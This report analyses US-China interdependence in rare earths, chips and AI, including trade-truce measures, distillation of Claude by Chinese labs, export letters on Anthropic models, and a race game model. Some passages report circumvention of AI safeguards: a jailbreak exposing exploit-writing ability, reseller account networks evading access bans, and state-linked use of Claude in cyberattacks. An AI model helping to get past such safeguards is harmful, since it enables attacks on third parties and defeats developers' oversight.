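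| Meteoric, Caldeira (Brazil) | Starts in 2028 or 2029; 8,000 tonnes by 2035 | Gupta; IEA |
| Arafura, Nolans (Australia) | 17,000 tonnes by 2035 | IEA |
| Tronox, Hamilton (United States) | Refinery with 12,000 tonnes by 2035 | IEA |

Far fewer companies outside China plan to make magnets than to mine or refine rare earths. The IEA expects demand for magnet rare earths outside China to reach about 60,000 tonnes a year by 2035. If companies complete every project they have announced, mines outside China would supply more than 50,000 tonnes and refineries less than 40,000, but magnet and alloy factories could use only about 18,000, or 30% of demand. MP Materials in the United States and Neo Performance Materials in Estonia both opened magnet plants in 2025, but the industry would need several times the capacity now planned to meet the expected demand.

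The US government has also begun to finance the production of heavy rare earths. It lent MP Materials $150 million to build a separation plant and approved a $465 million loan to a Brazilian mine whose clay is rich in dysprosium and terbium.

Most projects for the other materials are small or at an early stage. The American government is funding a demonstration plant in Louisiana to recover gallium from industrial waste. One company began mining antimony in Montana in November 2025, a month after another started building a mine in Idaho. Two American plants make purified graphite for batteries. A proposed graphite mine in Alaska could produce 175,000 tonnes a year, more than twice what the United States now uses, but its owner has finished only the feasibility study.

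It is doubtful that all this will happen on schedule. Governments of advanced economies promised around $65 billion for critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, but have paid out far less. Investment in critical minerals fell by 9% that year. Rare earth prices have been about three times as volatile as crude oil prices, and a fall could bankrupt a new refinery before it has paid for itself. In June 2026 China imposed export controls on MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two of the companies that the US government is relying on. Gupta forecasts that China's share of the output of seven listed producers will fall only from 68% in 2026 to 63% in 2030.

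The United States and its allies could reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths at a relatively small cost. The IEA estimates that meeting all demand for magnet rare earths outside China would take about $60 billion over ten years, less than a tenth of what the largest American technology companies are spending on data centres in 2026 alone. Customers can also use less, as Japan did when it cut its demand for rare earths by 30% after China restricted exports in 2010. Washington is also coordinating supply chains with its partners, including through the Pax Silica group.

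Stockpiles would help sooner than new plants. The IEA estimates that holding a year's worth of exposed magnet rare earth imports for all countries outside China would have a net cost of about $200 million a year. In February 2026, the United States announced Project Vault, a $12 billion public-private stockpile of minerals. A year's stock would have easily covered the delays of 2025, but it would run out long before a company could open a new mine.

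## How have the two sides used these dependencies against each other?

Weaponised interdependence means using control over a chokepoint to coerce or watch other states. The United States has long done this to China with chips, and China has done it to the United States with minerals since December 2024. Both governments have since suspended some of their harshest measures, but only until January 2027.

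### Which positions in a network give power?

The idea comes from two American political scientists. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, begin with the observation that global networks tend to grow lopsided, so that a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected economic ties to leave countries vulnerable to each other, which would make coercion less useful. Farrell and Newman reply that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways:

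- The chokepoint effect: the state cuts an adversary off from whatever passes through the hub.
- The panopticon effect: the state collects information at the hub about what its adversaries are doing.

The state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies involved. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could use both effects in financial messaging, the system banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for ordering them to cut off other countries.

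The main hub of chip manufacturing is in Taiwan, but the United States has authority over it through the foreign direct product rule. China's mineral refineries are on its own territory, but its legal tools are newer. Its export control law dates from 2020, and detailed rules on dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) took effect only on 1 December 2024. Chinese licences also have a panopticon effect, because applicants must disclose who will use the goods and for what.

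In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Fishman argues that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint. Nvidia has more than 85% of the AI chip market by Fishman's count, and China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. But a near monopoly is not always enough. China gained little lasting leverage when it restricted gallium. The target must also need the material in quantities that it cannot easily stockpile or buy through other countries.

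Using a chokepoint also weakens it. A company will pay for a second supplier if

p × L > c

where p is the yearly chance of a cut-off, L is the loss it would cause and c is the extra cost of the second supplier. If a cut-off would cost a factory $100 million and a second supplier costs $1 million more a year, the second supplier is worth paying for once the chance of a cut-off passes 1%. While supplies flow freely, most buyers assume that the chance is lower than that. A single cut-off changes their minds, and governments often then subsidise the alternative, which lowers c as well.

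### The first minerals ban, December 2024

The Biden administration widened its chip controls again in early December 2024, and China's commerce ministry retaliated the next day. The ministry's notice, reprinted in 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026), banned exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes. It also said that China would in principle refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and would check more strictly who used its graphite and for what. Anyone in any country who passed such Chinese goods on to Americans would be legally liable, so China, like the United States, was claiming authority over companies abroad.

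The ban did not change American chip policy. Within weeks, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule and tightened the rules for foundries. American gallium imports rose in 2025 despite the ban.

### The rare earth licences, April 2025

China's next measure did far more damage. In early April 2025 President Trump announced a new 34% tariff on Chinese goods. China matched it and, on 4 April, began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium) and of magnets that contain some of these elements. The requirement applies to exports to every country, so buyers could not avoid it by ordering through Canada or Japan.

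Although the April rules banned nothing outright, officials could do a lot of harm by taking weeks over each application. Ford closed a plant in Chicago in May, according to the investment firm Evli. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann, 2025) describes buyers across North America, Europe and East Asia scrambling for supplies within weeks. A few manufacturers of electronics, special alloys and even defence components began to discuss cutting shifts.

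Meanwhile American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145%, enough to stop most trade. The two governments met in Geneva in May and cut their new tariffs to 10%, suspending the other 24 percentage points of the original 34%. The United States soon complained that China was still slow to license rare-earth exports, and it restricted sales of chip-design software to China. After more talks in June, China promised faster licences and the United States lifted the software restrictions. In July it also let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, which Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said was part of the deal over magnets.

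The April licences therefore helped China win a concession on chips, which the December 2024 ban had not done. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said in a June speech that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths and put the United States in a "crunch". Henry Farrell quotes the speech in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Programmable Mutter), which introduces a newer essay he wrote with Newman. The two now argue that the United States has to prepare for a world in which other countries also control chokepoints, and that the Trump administration is badly suited to the task.

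### The October 2025 rules and the truce

The United States began the next escalation on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. The rule extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, which brought in thousands of Chinese subsidiaries at once.

China replied on 9 October. 中金在线's *涉超硬材料、稀土、锂电池等出口管制 商务部、海关总署连发4则公告* (2025) collects four of its notices, which cover superhard materials, equipment and supplies for processing rare earths, more of the rare earths themselves, and lithium batteries with their artificial graphite. Another notice, the ministry's Announcement No. 61, reached goods made abroad. It would have worked like this:

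1. A company outside China makes a listed product, such as a magnet.
2. Chinese rare earths on the control list make up at least 0.1% of its value.
3. The company needs a licence from Beijing before it can ship the product to any other country, even if neither the seller nor the buyer is Chinese.

A magnet worth $1,000 would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained one dollar's worth of the listed materials, a threshold of 0.1%. The traditional American threshold for foreign-made goods bound for China is 25%. China also said it would refuse licences for military users, and would decide case by case on goods for making advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses. If China had enforced these rules strictly, it would have had some say over the supply chains of TSMC, ASML and their customers.

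Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff from 1 November. Negotiators settled most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Each side suspended its newest measures for a year. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, and China suspended the October controls before the rule on foreign-made goods had taken effect. China also promised to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year. On 9 November, China's Ministry of Commerce also suspended the second clause of the December 2024 notice until 27 November 2026 (*公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定*, 2025).

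The concession on the Affiliates Rule was unusual because American governments have generally said that export controls protect national security and are not negotiable. Washington traded this one away within six weeks of issuing it.

### What is suspended, and until when?

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The summits preserved the trade truce and produced an agreement to talk about AI, but they did not produce a permanent agreement to replace the truce. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension on 23 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng to explore "a bigger deal". Bessent said China was buying the promised soybeans but too little of other farm products.

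The two governments put the extension of their trade truce into effect in November. China acted a day before the truce was due to expire (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026), and its pause on its October 2025 controls now runs to 10 January (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The United States extended 178 exclusions from some of its older tariffs on China to 9 January (IANS, *US extends 178 China tariff exclusions to January 9*, 2026). Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) gives the fullest list of what each side extended, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) covers the Affiliates Rule.

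On 24 November, China separately extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The extension runs from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to the ministry's notice, reprinted in Xinhua's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026). It therefore ends 17 days after the rest of the truce, which expires on 10 January. The Straits Times wrote that the extension brought the ban into line with the measures expiring on 10 January, while analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said only that the dates roughly matched.

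The suspension never covered the same notice's first clause, which bans exports to American military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) points out.

| Measure | Imposed by | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US; stricter checks on graphite | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027 | Xinhua |
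| October 2025 controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | AsiaOne |
| 24% tariff on American goods | China | Suspended for two months from 10 November | Ma |
| Restrictions on 27 American organisations | China | Suspended for two months from 10 November, but Chinese sellers still need approval | Ma |
| Special port fees on the other side's ships | Both | Suspended until 9 or 10 January 2027 | Ma |
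| Affiliates Rule | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | DIGITIMES |
| Exemptions from older tariffs for 178 types of Chinese goods | United States | Extended to 9 January 2027 | IANS |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | China | In force for all countries | AsiaOne |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | China | In force | Global Times |
| 10% tariff on American goods | China | In force | Ma |
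| Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines | United States | In force, and stricter since November 2026 | BIS |

The measures still in force matter more than the suspended ones. China's April 2025 export licence requirements stopped car factories, and China can delay licences again without announcing anything. American officials still complain that magnet shipments arrive too slowly (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*).

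The tariff part of the truce has also become unstable. A court ruling voided the American tariffs that the truce had suspended, and Washington plans new ones under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. China's tariff commission warned that it would adjust its own tariffs in response, according to Xinhua's *国务院关税税则委员会发布公告调整对原产于美国的进口商品加征关税措施* (2026).

### Why Beijing held back in November 2026

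On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States published its rule on remote access to chips. Stan describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology controls and China keeps critical minerals flowing. China's foreign ministry said the rule ran "counter to the consensus reached between the two sides". Beijing could have retaliated by simply letting its suspension of the gallium ban lapse on 27 November, but it extended the suspension three days early.

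Chinese scholars attributed this mainly to patience. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing wanted to uphold what the two presidents had agreed, and that different American agencies have "different practices". He said China had "many options" and would decide on its response once it knew how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, but could escalate again if Washington's next move on chips went further.

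Zhou probably blamed the agencies as a courtesy to Trump, so that Beijing could object to the rule without accusing him of breaking a promise. The Treasury had helped direct the writing of the rule, and its secretary negotiates the truce.

It is easier to believe that Beijing wanted to wait and see. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to get a licence, so nobody could yet know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. The rule also still lets Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States. But Beijing will have to decide again on the gallium ban by 27 January, three weeks before the licence deadline.

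Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm. The Communist Party holds a leadership congress in 2027, and purges at the top of the party are taking up his attention. Before the rule came out, Ryan Hass, who advised President Obama on China, said Beijing hoped to prolong a "fragile stability", according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026).

Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested another motive, that the Chinese might have announced the extension early to send Trump a message. Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia on 12 November and returned after Trump lobbied the company. Wilder called Huang's return a "huge victory" for the Chinese. Zhao denied that China was rewarding it, and there is no evidence of a connection.

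Washington may soon make the "next chip move" Zhao had in mind. The defence bill before Congress contains new controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and a trade investigation due to finish by the end of the year could bring new tariffs.

### Does mutual vulnerability deter escalation?

Mutual vulnerability does not reliably deter escalation. The two countries already depended on each other in the spring of 2025, when tariffs reached 145% and magnet exports stopped. Neither government had yet experienced how much a cut-off would hurt, and Washington in particular seems to have underestimated the harm from losing the magnets.

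The events of autumn 2025 fit the claim better. In the spring the two sides backed down only after factories had begun to close, but in October they did so within three weeks, before the worst measures had taken effect. Both sides had probably learned to take each other's threats seriously. That is only one comparison, though, and Trump may have had other reasons to want a deal, such as soybean sales.

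Since then, both sides have taken smaller steps despite their vulnerability. China put export controls on MP Materials and USA Rare Earth in June 2026, in the middle of the truce. The United States issued its remote access rule in November, although China could have cut off gallium within days. Neither step came close to a full cut-off of chips or magnets. This suggests that mutual vulnerability limits how far the two sides go but still leaves them plenty of room to hurt each other.

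### Does the truce only buy time?

The other claim is that the truce is just a pause in which each side works to need the other less. Both are doing that. The United States is stockpiling minerals and paying for mines and refineries, while China is steering its companies towards Huawei's chips. Freymann's essay, as its title suggests, treats the shock of April 2025 as a reason to break China's hold on minerals, and the inequality above predicts the same reaction from any buyer who has experienced a cut-off.

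But neither side will end its dependence on the other soon. Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to last until about 2030, and the magnet factories now planned outside China would still fall far short of demand in 2035. Extending the truce by two months makes almost no difference on that scale. The two countries' vulnerability to each other will therefore keep restraining both governments for years, whatever they intend the truce to achieve.

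Mutual dependence may not restrain the two sides equally. On these forecasts, China could overcome the worst of its dependence on foreign memory chips several years before the United States and its allies can make enough magnets. Chip controls would then worry Beijing less, while a halt in Chinese magnet exports would still close American car factories. A year's stock of rare earths would reduce that danger far sooner than new magnet factories could.

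Each government is also trying to keep the other dependent for longer. American controls on chipmaking machines slow China's efforts to replace foreign chips. China's restrictions on magnet-making technology, and its controls on MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, slow the American search for other suppliers. The truce has suspended none of these measures.

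## Which models, methods and researchers still cross the border?

American companies build products on Chinese open-weight models, Chinese developers train their models with methods that Americans published, and many researchers in American laboratories studied in China. In 2026 both governments began to restrict parts of this exchange. A US order in June cut users off from two Anthropic models, and in October China proposed export controls on its own most advanced AI technology.

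### Chinese models in American products

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese developers' models accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers' models for about 16%. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because one company may automatically download the same model hundreds of times while another runs a single copy for millions of customers.

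Some American companies have said which Chinese models they use. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a popular American coding tool, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes the spread of Chinese models abroad to lower prices and improving capabilities.

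This dependence is much milder than the dependence on magnets. China could withhold only future models, and an American company could then switch to a weaker American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo, or pay for a closed one.

### Methods travel in both directions

Nearly all language models, including Chinese ones, use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. DeepSeek's first large language model mostly followed the design of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

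DeepSeek has also improved on American methods and published the results. In 2017 OpenAI described a way to train a model by trial and error that usually needs a second large model to estimate how well the first should be doing. In 2024 DeepSeek published a version without the second model, called group relative policy optimisation:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
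3. The program works out each answer's advantage, which is (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If two of eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Dropping the second model saves memory and compute, which matters to a company short of chips. American developers adopted the method too, including the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

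Researchers collaborate directly across the border less often than they borrow each other's models and methods. *Wired* magazine found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. That is just under 3%, about the same share as in 2024. But 292 papers with authors at Chinese institutions used the transformer and 106 used Llama, while 63 with authors at American organisations used Qwen. Stanford HAI found that the number of joint US-China papers on AI roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, although it grew by only about 2% in 2021.

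### Where Chinese researchers work

China educates far more leading AI researchers than it used to, and more of them now work there. The research group MacroPolo found that 47% of the leading researchers in its sample from NeurIPS 2022 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019. Over those years, the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. In the Carnegie Endowment's sample from the 2025 conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The two groups' samples may not match exactly, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large shift.

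Researchers who have already settled in the United States mostly stay. Carnegie also traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. But fewer researchers are arriving. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a Stanford HAI finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in 2025 alone. These figures imply that for every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in 2024 and 11 in 2025. They cover all nationalities, so they do not show how many Chinese researchers stayed away. If the fall continues, the United States will gradually lose its advantage in talent as people retire or leave and fewer arrive to replace them.

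### How distillation narrows a gap

When a developer distils a stronger model (the teacher) into its own (the student), training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the teacher's answer | question and answer so far)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher actually wrote. This is the ordinary training calculation applied to better text.

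Distillation saves the student model a great deal of trial and error. If the student solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, it would need about 1,000 attempts to produce each correct example to learn from, while a teacher that succeeds half the time would produce one about every two attempts. The student still needs a good base model and the compute to train it. Copying alone is unlikely to take it far past its teacher, so distillation helps a follower catch up more than it helps it overtake.

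Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes uses of its Claude models beyond copying their answers. It alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade other answers for use in trial-and-error training, and rephrase replies on politically sensitive subjects in ways Chinese censors would accept. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

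Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It says the laboratories evaded this restriction through resellers who run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' questions with those of ordinary customers.

### The accusations and the Chinese reply

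Anthropic published its first figures in February 2026 and much larger ones in September. The figures cover different periods, so the table also gives a daily average where the dates make it possible to calculate one.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period | Average a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported February 2026 | – | Anthropic |
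| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reported February 2026 | – | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported February 2026 | – | Anthropic |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days, March and April 2026 | 20,000 | EconoTimes |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million | EconoTimes |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 | EconoTimes |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days, June and July 2026 | 200,000 | EconoTimes |
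| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days, July 2026 | 860,000 | EconoTimes |

Anthropic had already complained about Alibaba in a letter to two US senators in June. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the letter alleged 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Those dates overlap with the period in the table, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

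If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 150 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the 20 trillion in the training example at the start of this report, but those tokens would be far more useful for training than average text because they concentrate on skills the student model lacks.

Other American companies have reported the same practice. Just Security writes that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024, and that Google documented attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models.

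The US government took up the complaint in April, when the White House accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" campaigns. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to TechRadar. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). On 8 September three security agencies issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI). The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

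China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including Americans, and promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that Anthropic also used its accusation to argue for chip export controls.

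DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. It said it had not deliberately trained R1's base model on other companies' outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers may explain some resemblance between models, but they are irrelevant to the later allegations about fake accounts.

Anthropic objects to covert access that broke its terms of service, not to distillation itself. It competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check most of the account data behind its figures. The reports from OpenAI, Google and the US agencies make it likely that large-scale distillation took place, but they do not show how much it contributed to any Chinese model.

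The founder of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly forbade its researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This is indirect evidence that distillation helps, since the company would probably not have expected slower progress otherwise.

### What Washington and Anthropic have done about it

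As of June 2026, export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The accusations, diplomatic messages and advisory added pressure but did not by themselves stop anyone from buying access through a reseller.

Anthropic's own defences may have done more. According to early results it reported in October, its safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99% while blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, distilling Claude was probably important to their developers, although tighter chip controls could have the same effect. The strength of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, is not much of a test, because the company could have collected data before the safeguards took effect.

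The November rule on remote access to chips may be a bigger threat to Moonshot. The company usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Distillation cannot replace that compute, because Moonshot also needs chips to train a model on the answers it collects.

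### The American letter on Mythos and Fable

The abandoned diffusion rule would have restricted exports of chips and of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a quicker tool that requires no public rule. Such a letter tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic could no longer provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person without a licence, even a foreigner living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the department apparently acted because someone had found a way past the safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

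Anthropic could not quickly separate Americans from foreigners, so it switched off both Mythos, the more specialised model, and Fable, the more widely used one, for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. On 1 July foreign users regained access to Fable, with tighter safeguards.

Chinese customers officially lost little, because Anthropic did not sell to them. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost tools in the middle of their work, without warning or contractual remedy. The French president said publicly that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. The possibility that Washington would deny Europe GPS in a crisis was enough for Europe to build Galileo, despite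 decades of alliance.

The letter no longer has an immediate effect, but it set a precedent. Lawyers described it as the first time export controls were enforced against access to a running model. Until then, using American software over the internet from abroad had generally not counted as an export.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code by itself, and of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. It would restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws, and could restrict models with at least two trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than two trillion parameters, according to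 PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

For restricted models, the rules would depend on how the technology leaves China. The commerce ministry explained the main cases to Xinhua:

| How a Chinese company provides a restricted model abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Small version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
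| Installation in the company's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, but can be automatic |
| Other installation abroad | Licence needed |
| New open-weight release | Licence needed, but can be automatic |
| Technology already public | Outside the controls |

The draft therefore does not restrict the kind of access that the American letter cut off. A foreign company could keep using a Chinese model over the internet, but it would need Beijing's approval to run a restricted, unpublished model on its own computers. The ministry says the rules target no particular country, and it promises easier licensing for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes.

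The automatic licence for open-weight releases protects the current exchange, but it also gives officials a record of each release and a chance to stop it. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Exporters already have to register the listed technologies before sending them abroad. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

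### Does openness make AI safer?

Users can keep running an open-weight model even if its developer stops supplying it. A hospital or power company that lost access to Fable in June could have kept using a Chinese model on its own machines, for example to look for flaws in its software. Published methods let researchers in both countries repeat each other's experiments and check the results. Governments also have a poor record of holding back this kind of knowledge. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that American controls on strong encryption failed in the 1990s as the methods spread through academic papers and free software.

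The case against openness is that dangerous abilities spread in the same way. Days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, British and American government testers measured its ability to carry out cyberattacks:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of a program through its flaws, 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
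| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have found those models less useful for attacks than the table suggests.

Closed models can also be misused. In September 2025 Anthropic detected that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to target about 30 organisations, with the model doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could see the activity and shut down the accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do once someone is running a private copy.

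Anthropic argues that distillation makes this worse because the copy acquires the original model's abilities without its safeguards. But users can remove safeguards from almost any open-weight model, distilled or not, so distillation adds little to that danger. Its more serious effect is that faster copying leaves companies less time to find and repair flaws with the stronger closed models before open-weight models catch up in cybersecurity.

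Papers and model parameters should therefore be treated differently. Publishing methods for testing and controlling models is mostly beneficial, because it gives attackers little they can use directly. Publishing the parameters of a model that can break into networks by itself is riskier, because no one can withdraw them if the tests turn out to have missed something.

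## Is this a race that neither side can afford to slow?

The United States and China are probably not in a race that forces both to keep up their pace, although a country that slowed down alone would take a real risk. In a simple model, a government does better to race if the risk of disaster is low, or if it expects the other side to race anyway. Nobody has measured the risk of disaster, and it is doubtful that China is racing towards the same goal as the leading American companies.

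### The argument for racing

The argument for racing starts from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposes a race but explains why a country might want to win one. A developer could build an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, run 10,000 copies and have them design their own successors. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a year would bring a decade of progress. A rival three months behind, roughly where the best Chinese models are now, would begin the same process after the leader had made two and a half years of progress.

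Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the leading country using such AI to develop a cyberweapon that destroys another country's infrastructure, sensors that reveal hidden nuclear submarines, and a missile defence that makes retaliation impossible. AI workers could also make the country with the most chips far richer than the rest. At the extreme, one state could dictate terms to all the others, perhaps permanently. A government that held back alone would therefore be relying on no other country developing such AI.

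Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a common argument that America should slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further, calling Chinese "global dominance" the greatest single risk of AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Some people who fear losing control of AI also want the United States to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the country stop and work on safety at the critical moment, whereas a country level with its rival could not risk stopping. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he takes for granted that China would wait quietly while America pulled ahead and that the American government would choose to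 use its lead for safety work.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. But Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. When asked that month whether the industry should slow down, President Trump replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way.

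### A worked game

Suppose each government either races or holds back, with the following payoffs. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing also brings a chance p of a disaster, such as losing control of an AI, that costs both countries 10. To begin with, let p be the same whether one country races or both do. The United States then compares its options:

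- If China holds back, racing is worth 4 − 10p and holding back is worth 3. Racing pays if p is below 0.1.
- If China races, racing is worth 2 − 10p and holding back is worth 1 − 10p. Racing always pays, because holding back would not remove the danger.

China faces the same choice. With p below 0.1, both countries race whatever each expects the other to do, and each gets 2 − 10p when it could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the situation that supporters of racing describe.

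With p above 0.1, mutual restraint becomes stable too, because neither side gains by being the only one to race. Mutual racing is still stable as well, so the outcome depends on trust. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability q, holding back pays when

q > 1 ÷ (10p)

Washington would have to be more than 50% confident that Beijing would show restraint if the risk of disaster were 20%, but just over 20% confidence would be enough if the risk were 50%.

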